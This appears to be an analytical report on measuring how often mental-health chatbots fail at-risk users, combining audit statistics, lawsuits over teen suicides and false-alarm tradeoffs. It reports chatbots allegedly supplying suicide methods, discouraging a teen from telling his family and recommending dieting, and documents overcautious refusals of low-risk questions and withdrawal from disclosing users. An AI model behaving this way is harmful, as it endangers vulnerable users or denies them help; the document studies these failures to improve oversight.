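Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. One of them, Thomas Hull, had asked the FDA's advisers to affirm that products like Ash can remain low-risk. The company had an obvious interest in finding few failures, although the paper describes the three failures in detail and explains the main weakness of its method. An outside auditor could remove much of the doubt by reading a random sample of the unread conversations.

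### Why tests and audits differ so much

The same model's failure rate can vary widely between tests. Stamatis and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 through several published tests. It gave harmful replies to 29% of one set of prompts about self-harm and suicide, but none in 2,000 attempts on another set covering suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The second set consisted of openly dangerous requests, which nearly every recent model refuses.

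The choice of cases therefore explains much of the gap between tests and real use. Suppose a share *h* of at-risk conversations are hard, and the chatbot fails in a share *a* of the hard ones and a share *b* of the others. Then

failure rate = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

If a chatbot fails in 9% of hard conversations and 0.2% of the others, its overall failure rate is about 0.6% when one conversation in 20 is hard and 4.6% when half are. For the example service, that means roughly 500 or 3,600 failures a year. Tests can measure the two failure rates, *a* and *b*, but only a study of real conversations can measure *h*, the share that are hard.

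The system tested may also differ. In the published tests, Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash's model without its classifier, whereas the audit covered both. The tests mostly checked for dangerous content and the audit checked for missing crisis resources, so the audit's low rate doesn't show that the tests were too pessimistic. Differences between the apps people use and the bare models researchers test may matter less than expected, because Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer inside the companies' own apps.

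Chatbots in the test with simulated teenagers missed about half of the indirect suicide risks, and a language model used to audit real conversations may miss the same kinds of signs. The audit would then count those conversations as ordinary and report too low a failure rate. Tests avoid this problem because their designers know which simulated users are in danger.

An auditor could combine the two methods by mixing simulated at-risk conversations into the real ones and counting how many of the simulated ones the scanner finds. If it found 95% of those with open statements but only 50% of those with indirect signs, the real number of indirect cases would probably be about twice what the scanner reported. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

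### What clinicians' disagreement does to a threshold

Clinicians often disagree about which replies are failures. OpenAI's raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Other researchers use scales on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rein and colleagues report 0.64, and Mock and colleagues report 0.55. When Rein and colleagues had clinicians label each turn of a conversation separately, agreement fell to about 0.03, and the researchers dropped the measure.

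The psychologists who reviewed Ash agreed on 97% of conversations, but their task was simpler than judging whether a reply was good. They only had to decide whether a risk was present and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources.

When clinicians disagree about which replies are failures, their errors can far outnumber the failures that a low threshold allows. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time, and each misjudges good and bad replies equally often and independently of the other, then each is wrong about 15% of the time. A single clinician would report a failure rate of about 15% for a perfect chatbot and 16% for one that failed in 1% of conversations. Taking the majority verdict of three such clinicians would lower the rate reported for a perfect chatbot to about 6%, still some 60 times a threshold of 0.1%.

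This calculation is too pessimistic for flagrant failures. Nearly every clinician would recognize a reply that urged someone to die, and the experts' disagreements were over replies to hard cases. A limit as low as 0.1% is therefore workable for encouragement of suicide, but not for a vague category such as "inadequate support."

Some disagreements between clinicians are about values, so more training won't remove them. The clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues struggled to balance asking teenagers about possible dangers against giving them new worries. A regulator would have to choose how many clinicians must object before a reply counts as a failure, and that choice could change the failure rate severalfold. If at least one of three clinicians objected to 30 replies in 1,000, at least two objected to 12, and all three objected to 4, the failure rate could be 3%, 1.2% or 0.4%.

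Language models can apply a chosen standard more consistently than clinicians. The three-model panel that Rein and colleagues used agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. Researchers can use such a panel to check whether a new version of a chatbot does worse than the last one, but not to decide whose standard is right. On the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5 never gave a direct answer, GPT-5.1 did so 13.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 0.2% of the time. Almost all of the increase in GPT-5.1 came from a single question, and a company could have caught it by running the same test before release.

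## What the known deaths and other incidents can and cannot show

Tests and audits count bad replies, but they rarely show what happened to the people who received them. News reports and lawsuits describe what happened to particular people, but there is usually no way to tell from them how common those experiences were.

### Tessa, the helpline's chatbot

In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association was about to close its human helpline and was promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, and in a randomized trial with about 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, the chatbot had reduced concerns about weight and shape. Then Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted screenshots in which it recommended counting calories and weighing oneself regularly. A psychologist who tested it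 got similar advice. The association took Tessa offline almost immediately.

Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a feature that let Tessa generate its own answers. The association said it had not approved the change, while Cass said their contract allowed it. Nobody has shown that Tessa injured anyone, but several people could reproduce the harmful response, and the trial of the scripted version did not protect against it.

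Tessa is unusual because we know roughly how many people used it. The association's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had, and that she had not seen such replies before. But the number of failures is still unknown, because someone with anorexia might welcome dieting advice and not complain about it.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleges that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined. He died less than a year after he started using it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualized conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

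The chat excerpts are hard to classify one message at a time. In an exchange that *The New York Times* published, the character told the boy not to hurt himself. In the last exchange quoted in the lawsuit, he wrote that he would come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. A reviewer might pass that reply as role-play if they saw it alone, but after reading the earlier conversations they would probably call it harmful and would also ask why months of romantic role-play with a distressed child had continued.

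Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check could therefore count as a defect.

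In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases without disclosing terms or admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

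### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that he began confiding in it that autumn. They allege that in December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him, and that ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." They also allege that from January it gave him information about methods, sometimes along with crisis resources, and that it later discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans and offered to draft a suicide note.

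OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about repeatedly reaching out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to Bloomberg's Metz.

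In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts. According to The Decoder, the company says the family quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the excerpts represent the full transcripts.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a user received 5,000 replies over seven months, of which 100 recommended help and 25 were harmful. The failure rate would be 0.5% per reply, and referrals would outnumber harmful replies four to one. If the harmful replies came as the user's plans became more definite, neither figure would show it. If the parents' allegations are right, ChatGPT gave harmful responses and failed to detect the risk building over months. To detect such a pattern, a company would have to follow users over time, for example by counting those who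 disclosed suicidal thoughts in several different weeks without reaching a human helper.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California brought the Raine case together with others against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had grown to 33 by December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices made it a defective product.

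Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). The state accuses them of promoting ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit has ten counts and cites Adam Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors.

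Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A state may be able to prove deception from what a company knew and told the public, without proving that its chatbot caused any particular death.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the limits of a referral

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her best friend found the conversations on her laptop months after her death. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR, so her case is better documented than most. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rottenberg's human therapist did not know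 she was suicidal.

ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. The main issue here is missed risk in the broad sense, rather than encouragement, because the chatbot recognized that she was in danger but for months no person who could have acted on it found out. A company filing California's yearly report would count such a conversation only as a crisis referral.

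Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT is trained to recognize warning signs that emerge over time, encourage people to contact someone they trust, and connect them with local crisis services. This training might improve the advice ChatGPT gives, but Rottenberg had already received advice. A chatbot that could reach a counsellor or a chosen relative might have done more, but she might also have stopped confiding in it.

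Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. It may have, but a chat log can't show whom she would have told without it. The family did not sue, so there is no court case to test this.

### How a death comes to be counted

No one would have connected Rottenberg's death with a chatbot if her friend had not asked to see the laptop. Other families may never find a chat log, or may find one and keep it private. If the person used a freely downloadable model, the family has no obvious company to sue.

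The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, shows how much has to happen before a case abroad becomes public. He died in April 2026, and his family waited three months for information from the investigators examining his devices. His father eventually found American lawyers, who sued in October. The family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions, failed to respond adequately when he disclosed suicidal thoughts, and helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that two words from Greek ethics appeared 32 times in three sessions. If so, harm can develop over far fewer conversations than in the Raine case.

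Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says in its announcement of the suit that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That makes the chatbot a more plausible influence but doesn't establish that it caused his death, because investigators can miss distress that a teenager hides.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes a motion covering eight of the first cases, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only one of the three suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October concerned a death. The number of coordinated cases rose from 12 to 33, but this does not show that harm nearly tripled. Soon after the cases were brought together, OpenAI had reported that lawyers planned to file a number of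 new ones.

Volunteer databases collect incidents that never reach a court, but their entries vary widely in their sourcing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1026* rests on one person's account, posted on Substack, of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek endorsing suicide as a viable option while the person was venting. The same database's entry for Adam Raine's death includes OpenAI's statement about the litigation as one of its reports. Each entry counts as one incident. Counting reports instead would mostly measure publicity, and neither count includes the number of conversations that went well.

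### How many users would die anyway

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 140 of the example service's million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

If the 140 people kept to the average of five conversations a week, spread at random, about 75 of them would have talked to the chatbot in their last 24 hours. A journalist could report all 75 deaths accurately, and the chatbot might have caused none of them. Even a last conversation about suicide would not prove that the chatbot caused the death, since people at risk of suicide are the most likely to have one.

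The same background can hide deaths that a chatbot did cause, because chance alone would put the yearly total anywhere from about 117 to 163 in 19 years out of 20. A device maker would estimate the added deaths among 78,000 at-risk conversations by multiplying that number by the failure rate and by the chance that a failure leads to death.

| Failure rate | Chance that a failure leads to death | Added deaths a year | Total deaths a year |
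|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | About 140 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | About 141 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 7.8 | About 148 |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 39 | About 179 |

Only the effect in the last row would be noticeable in the total. In the third row, the chatbot would cause about eight deaths a year, too few to detect that way. A chatbot that prevented eight suicides a year would be just as hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

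A larger service doesn't solve the problem, because the expected number of suicides is itself uncertain. With a billion users, roughly ChatGPT's scale, the expected total would be 140,000, and chance would move the actual count by only about 0.5%. The third row would then mean 7,800 added deaths, far more than chance could explain, but an analyst who counted 147,800 deaths still would not know whether that was too many. The American suicide rate rose by about 4% between 2020 and 2021, which would add more than 5,000 deaths on this scale. The worldwide rate is closer to 9 per 100,000, and a chatbot's users differ from the general population in age, health and many other ways.

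### What would reveal an added risk

Researchers could detect a smaller effect with a case-control study. They would compare users who had died by suicide with similar users who were still alive, and check how many in each group had received a harmful response.

Suppose researchers studied 500 users who died after having at-risk conversations, and 15 of them (3%) had received a harmful response in the previous month. Among 2,000 living users who had also had such conversations, 20 (1%) had received one. The odds of having received a harmful response would be about three times as high among those who died, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 6. If the harmful responses explained the whole difference, they would account for roughly 10 of the 500 deaths, a 2% increase that would be too small to detect in the total number of deaths.

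The difference might instead arise because people close to suicide write more often and more darkly, which gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Researchers would have to match the two groups on how much they used the chatbot and on what they had disclosed before the harmful reply. Matching on later disclosures would be a mistake, because the harmful reply may itself have made the user worse.

The example service would take more than three and a half years to supply the 500 cases needed, even if all 140 expected deaths a year were among people who had had at-risk conversations. Small companies would have to pool their data, but a company with a billion users might have enough cases within weeks.

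Any such study needs the conversation logs and a reliable way to find out which users died. In the United States, approved researchers can match study participants with the National Death Index, a federal file of death records. Matching works best with a full name and birth date, but a chatbot account may have only an email address and a nickname. Official causes of death also take time to arrive, so companies would have to keep the relevant logs until the death records were available. An independent body could do the matching so that the company would not receive its users' death records and researchers would not see names beside intimate conversations.

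Coroners could help identify the cases that matching misses. The US government's National Violent Death Reporting System already collects the circumstances of suicides from coroners, medical examiners and police. If investigators routinely recorded whether the person had confided in a chatbot, fewer cases would depend on a friend finding the chats on the person's laptop. Researchers would still need to compare these records with chatbot use among living people.

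### What device makers have to report

Makers of medical devices in the United States must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even without proof that it did. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths too, so the regulator doesn't rely on the manufacturer alone. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

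This system would catch incidents that a count of deaths leaves out. If Tessa had been a regulated device, its maker might have had to report the dieting advice even if every user had ignored it. 988 centres already report serious events for review, but most chatbot companies have no comparable duty to a regulator.

Copying that system directly would work badly for chatbots. A company may never learn that a user has died, so coroners, emergency doctors and crisis lines would have to report deaths, as hospitals do. If they reported every suicide by a chatbot user, there could be more than 100,000 reports a year for a service with a billion users, most of them about deaths the chatbot did not contribute to. It would be better to require a report when a user dies or is seriously injured and the chat log shows some sign of failure, such as a harmful response or repeated disclosures that led to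 no action. The company should also have to report flagrant failures that hurt nobody.

Even mandatory reports would not give a rate. The FDA's device reports, like the car-crash reports, don't show how much people use each product, and some events also go unreported. Publicity also distorts the number of reports. After a widely covered death, more families would look for logs from the same chatbot and more doctors would ask about it, so reports could rise while the chatbot was improving. Reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, which researchers can then measure in other ways.

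### What a single transcript can prove

Some defects can be recognized from a single reply, without statistics. When Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot, recommended calorie counting to someone in recovery, a clinician could see that the reply was dangerous without knowing what happened to the other 2,500 users. The charity was right to switch Tessa off before anyone had calculated a failure rate. If a full transcript confirmed that a chatbot had helped a child hide suicidal plans from his parents, the company responsible, whether OpenAI or another, would have to answer for that reply even if it were one in a billion.

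A transcript can also provide evidence about causation in an individual case. If a user wrote that he was going to tell his mother, the chatbot advised against it, and he then wrote that he would stay silent, the advice probably influenced him. It is harder to show that he would have lived if he had told her. Courts deciding liability have to make such judgments about individuals without waiting for an estimate of the risk to everyone else.

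This argument requires the whole transcript, because excerpts can make a chatbot look much better or worse than it was. One hundred referrals might be a serious effort to get someone help, or the same sentence pasted above 100 dangerous answers. A judge can order the company to hand over the full transcript, but a regulator investigating incidents would need the same power.

Investigators who have the log can test how likely the model was to give a harmful reply. They can give the model the same conversation up to the point of failure, generate the next reply 1,000 times, and have clinicians score the results. They would need the same version of the model and whatever it had stored about the user. If 300 of the replies were harmful, the company could not dismiss the original reply as a rare accident. It would still have to search its logs to learn how many other users had reached a similar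 point.

Axios quotes Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist of Transluce: "There are always going to be failures." She thinks the answer is to anticipate them and the edge cases. After each death is investigated, developers can test their next model on the conversation involved before releasing it. A regulator could require every company to run that test, including companies with no incidents among their users that have become public yet.

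## How low a failure rate can be proved, and how many false alarms it brings

A company that has corrected its chatbot after a death might test it on 1,000 similar conversations and find no harmful replies. That result is encouraging, but a chatbot that fails once in 2,000 conversations would pass the same test about 61% of the time.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

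The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures in *n* conversations. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, that probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, *n* conversations would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | At-risk conversations without a failure | Time at the example service |
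|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.4 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 weeks |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 20 weeks |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 38 years |

At ten minutes per conversation, clinicians would need 500 hours to read 3,000 conversations and 5,000 hours to read 30,000. A service with a billion users would collect 3 million at-risk conversations in two weeks, but reading them would take 500,000 hours.

Many safety tests are too small to prove even the failure rate in the second row. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100 prompts. On one popular set of 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of showing no failures.

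The table also assumes that someone has already picked out the at-risk conversations. About one user in 667 has one in a given week, so reviewers who chose users at random would have to read a week of conversations from about 2 million people to find 3,000. A scanner is much faster, but the sample then excludes any at-risk conversations it misses. Testing with simulated users avoids the search, but Kaur points out that, without evidence linking the test to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the real failure rate.

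A test that permits no failures can easily reject good chatbots too. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against bad chatbots and rejects fewer good ones.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The 95% is only a convention. Kaur would instead decide how much evidence to require by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose a regulator considers the first mistake 100 times as bad and initially thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. It would need about 9,200 conversations without a failure before approving the chatbot. Someone who believes that chatbots prevent many suicides would consider delay more harmful and accept less evidence.

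### When reviewers make mistakes

A count of zero harms means little if nobody looked carefully for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly harms were looked for before drawing conclusions from their absence.

If a reviewer catches only 80% of failures and finds none in *n* conversations, the result supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(0.8 × *n*), or 3.75/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% then takes 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 37,500, or 25 weeks of the example service's at-risk traffic.

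The 80% is itself an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the reviewer caught 40 of 50 known failures, the true share could be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the company would need about 4,500 conversations. If the reviewer misses half of the failures in conversations with indirect signs, the company would need 6,000 of those conversations.

Reviewers also flag good replies by mistake, and language models used as judges do this too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both errors with a formula from medical screening. Applied to failures, it is

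true failure rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* is the share of good replies it flags. If a judge with an *s* of 80% and an *f* of 1% flags 2% of conversations, the corrected failure rate is about 1.3%.

This works badly for very low rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same two error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the judge in the example would flag 1.08% of conversations from a chatbot exactly at the limit, and 1% from a perfect one. To tell the two chatbots apart, the company would have to know *f* very precisely. By the paper's formula, people would have to label about 43,000 good replies, which is 14 times the number of conversations they would have to read to run the test without a judge.

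It is simpler to have clinicians check everything the judge flags. In 3,750 conversations with a perfect chatbot, they would read about 38 false flags. The company would still have to allow for the failures the judge missed.

### When conversations resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that each conversation is an independent trial, but ten conversations with one person reveal less about a chatbot than one conversation with each of ten people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and warns that some published confidence intervals for these tests are probably too narrow.

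Kaur uses a standard approximation to correct for this:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of conversations in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 3,000 conversations come from 300 users with ten each, and *ρ* is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 1,580 independent conversations. If no failures were found, the data would support an upper limit of 0.19% on the failure rate.

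Repeating the same question can have a much larger effect on the upper limit. In one safety test, Stamatis and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each of 20 requests 100 times and found no failures. Counting all 2,000 attempts as separate trials gives an upper limit of 0.15%. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the request, there were only 20 trials, and the limit is about 14%. Their other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. GPT-5.1 directly answered one very dangerous question 81% of the time, and that question accounted for most of its direct answers to such questions.

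Repeating a request is still useful for finding failures that a single reply would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers generated one reply to each, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when they generated 10,000 replies to each.

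Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rare failures with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one, so a reply that the original would produce a thousandth as often counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

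An investigator with access to the model could use this method on a conversation that preceded a death. But the result would apply only to that exact conversation, because even innocent rewording sometimes changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A company therefore needs to test many different conversations, with many replies to each.

### When the model changes

A record with no failures applies only to the version of the chatbot that produced it. If the example service replaces its model every six weeks, it collects 9,000 at-risk conversations per version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show a failure rate below 0.033%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 conversations with the same version.

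Combining test results from different versions of a model makes sense only if the versions behave alike. Stamatis and colleagues gave three successive OpenAI models the same ten prompts about self-harm and suicide. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. The average, 28%, would have greatly overstated GPT-5's rate and understated GPT-5.1's.

The company may also have to retest its judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on what it is judging, so they do not generally carry over from one AI system to another. A judge that caught 80% of the old model's failures might catch only 60% of the new one's.

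Frequent updates also make it easier to pass by luck. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of conversations has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If its maker made a trivial change after each failed test and ran the test again, the chatbot would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A regulator should therefore require companies to fix the size of a test in advance and disclose every attempt. For continuous monitoring, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

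Giving an update to 1% of users before everyone else reveals little about rare faults. A first week with 15 at-risk conversations and no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 18%. At that pace, collecting 3,000 such conversations would take almost four years. The company can instead run thousands of simulated conversations before release, then use real ones to check whether the simulations were realistic.

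### What three failures can show

When a test finds a few failures, a range of true failure rates could plausibly have produced them. The Ash audit found three failures in 800 flagged conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08% to 1.1%. Among the 536 conversations that probably involved real risk, the same three failures give an interval of about 0.12% to 1.6%. For the example service, that would mean about 90 to 1,300 failures a year.

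All three failures involved self-harm, and Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate for suicide risk at 0 in 20,000. But most of those conversations contained no suicide risk that could be missed. Even if all 536 had been about suicide, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.56%. Some were about self-harm, so the actual limit must be higher.

The audit also can't show whether Ash improved. There were three failures among 576 flagged conversations in September and none among 224 in December, but zero failures in 224 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.3%. These intervals account only for chance, not for any failures in the conversations that nobody read.

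### The cost of missing less

A company can miss fewer at-risk users by making its detector more sensitive, but the detector will then flag more people who are in no danger. Suppose the example service's detector catches 95% of the 1,500 at-risk users each week and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. It makes 1,425 correct flags and 9,985 false alarms. Only about one flag in eight is correct, because people in no danger outnumber people at risk by more than 600 to one.

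The table compares three invented settings for the detector.

| Setting | At-risk users missed | False alarms a week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 300 | 1,997 | 38% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |

Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 36 false alarms for each extra person caught, while moving from the second to the third adds almost 670.

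A larger share of the same detector's flags are correct where more users are at risk. If 1.5% of a therapy chatbot's users were at risk, 59% of the flags at the middle setting would be correct. A law that required every chatbot to use the same setting would therefore cause far more false alarms per correct flag in a homework helper than in a therapy app.

A second check can also reduce false alarms. Ash's classifier uses a fast filter to flag anything that might be relevant, then a slower language model to check each flag. If a check like this removed 90% of the example service's false alarms and 5% of its correct flags, 58% of the remaining flags would be right. But the service would miss 146 at-risk users each week instead of 75.

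### What caution does to users

The audit of Ash did not measure false alarms, but tests that Stamatis and colleagues ran on its model give some idea of how common they are. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers asked each one 100 times. Ash directly answered very-low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, 5.25% of the time, while three OpenAI models always did. On low-risk questions, which included how to help a friend who might be suicidal, Ash answered directly 26.6% of the time and the OpenAI models 89% to 93%.

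Ash did not simply become more cautious as questions became riskier. It answered medium-risk questions directly 18.3% of the time, and the safest questions less often. An indirect reply can still be kind, and a therapy chatbot may have good reason to ask why someone wants to know.

Ash also gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the self-harm and suicide prompts, while the OpenAI models failed 12% to 44% of the time on the same prompts. A regulator who looked only at those figures would see the benefit of Ash's caution but miss its drawbacks.

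A chatbot can also respond badly to someone who really is at risk by withdrawing from the conversation. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one at a time. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports that the model invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of its 829 replies. It was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh disclosure as at the first.

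The model tested in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to reach out to someone, so many of its replies might pass a simple checklist. But the paper argues that such replies may make users feel dismissed or abandoned and stop seeking help. It cites evidence that asking about suicide in a clinical setting does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. The study did not measure effects on real users, and it covered only one model, so other chatbots may behave differently.

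Detection also reduces users' privacy. Hanson explains that a company has to infer users' mental states and keep sensitive conversations, although Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health data. With 9,985 false alarms a week, the example service would create more than 500,000 records a year that wrongly suggest someone is at risk. The service could delete these records quickly, but reviewers need some of them to measure the detector's mistakes.

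Proving a low failure rate makes this conflict worse, because someone has to read thousands of real conversations. Removing names and other details helps, but Hanson notes that it can remove context needed to recognize risk. Asking for consent, as Ash's auditors did, respects users' choices, but the users who decline may have different kinds of conversations, in which the chatbot may fail more or less often.

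### When the response is a police visit

The most serious false alarms bring police or an ambulance to someone who neither needs nor wants them. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for the administrator of the 988 crisis line, cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults. In it, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that it would lead to forced hospitalization. Such visits are uncommon, but the fear of one may keep someone from writing about suicidal thoughts, and a detector would then miss them.

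Drapeau found that the 988 Lifeline centres that reported the data contacted emergency services in 2% of nearly 2 million calls. In 2007, the share of all calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 8.5% at another. Some of that gap may exist because the centres had different callers, but it suggests that even trained people disagree about when to send help.

*The Problem with 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, argues that the 988 crisis line should stop intervening without consent. Its 210 survey responses and 26 interviews describe forced hospitalization, police violence and lost trust, and it argues that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people are in particular danger. The hotline Trans Lifeline helped fund the research, and the participants may not resemble other callers, so the study can't show how often these harms occur. But the participants' accounts are a reason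 to treat an unnecessary visit as more than a minor inconvenience.

If the example service sent emergency responders to everyone it flagged, it would cause 11,410 visits a week, 9,985 of them to people who were not at risk. Most of the others wouldn't need a visit either. Of calls to 988, 2% lead to a dispatch. If the same share of the 1,500 at-risk users needed a visit, at most one visit in about 380 would be justified.

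How sure a company must be that someone needs a response therefore depends on what the response is. If it does an amount of good *g* when the person needs it and harm *c* when they don't, it is worthwhile only if the probability that they need it is greater than *c* / (*g* + *c*). The ratios below are invented.

| Response | Good if needed, compared with harm if not | Respond if the probability of need exceeds |
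|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number and keep talking | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Offer a human counsellor | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| Send emergency services without consent | 1 to 1 | 50% |

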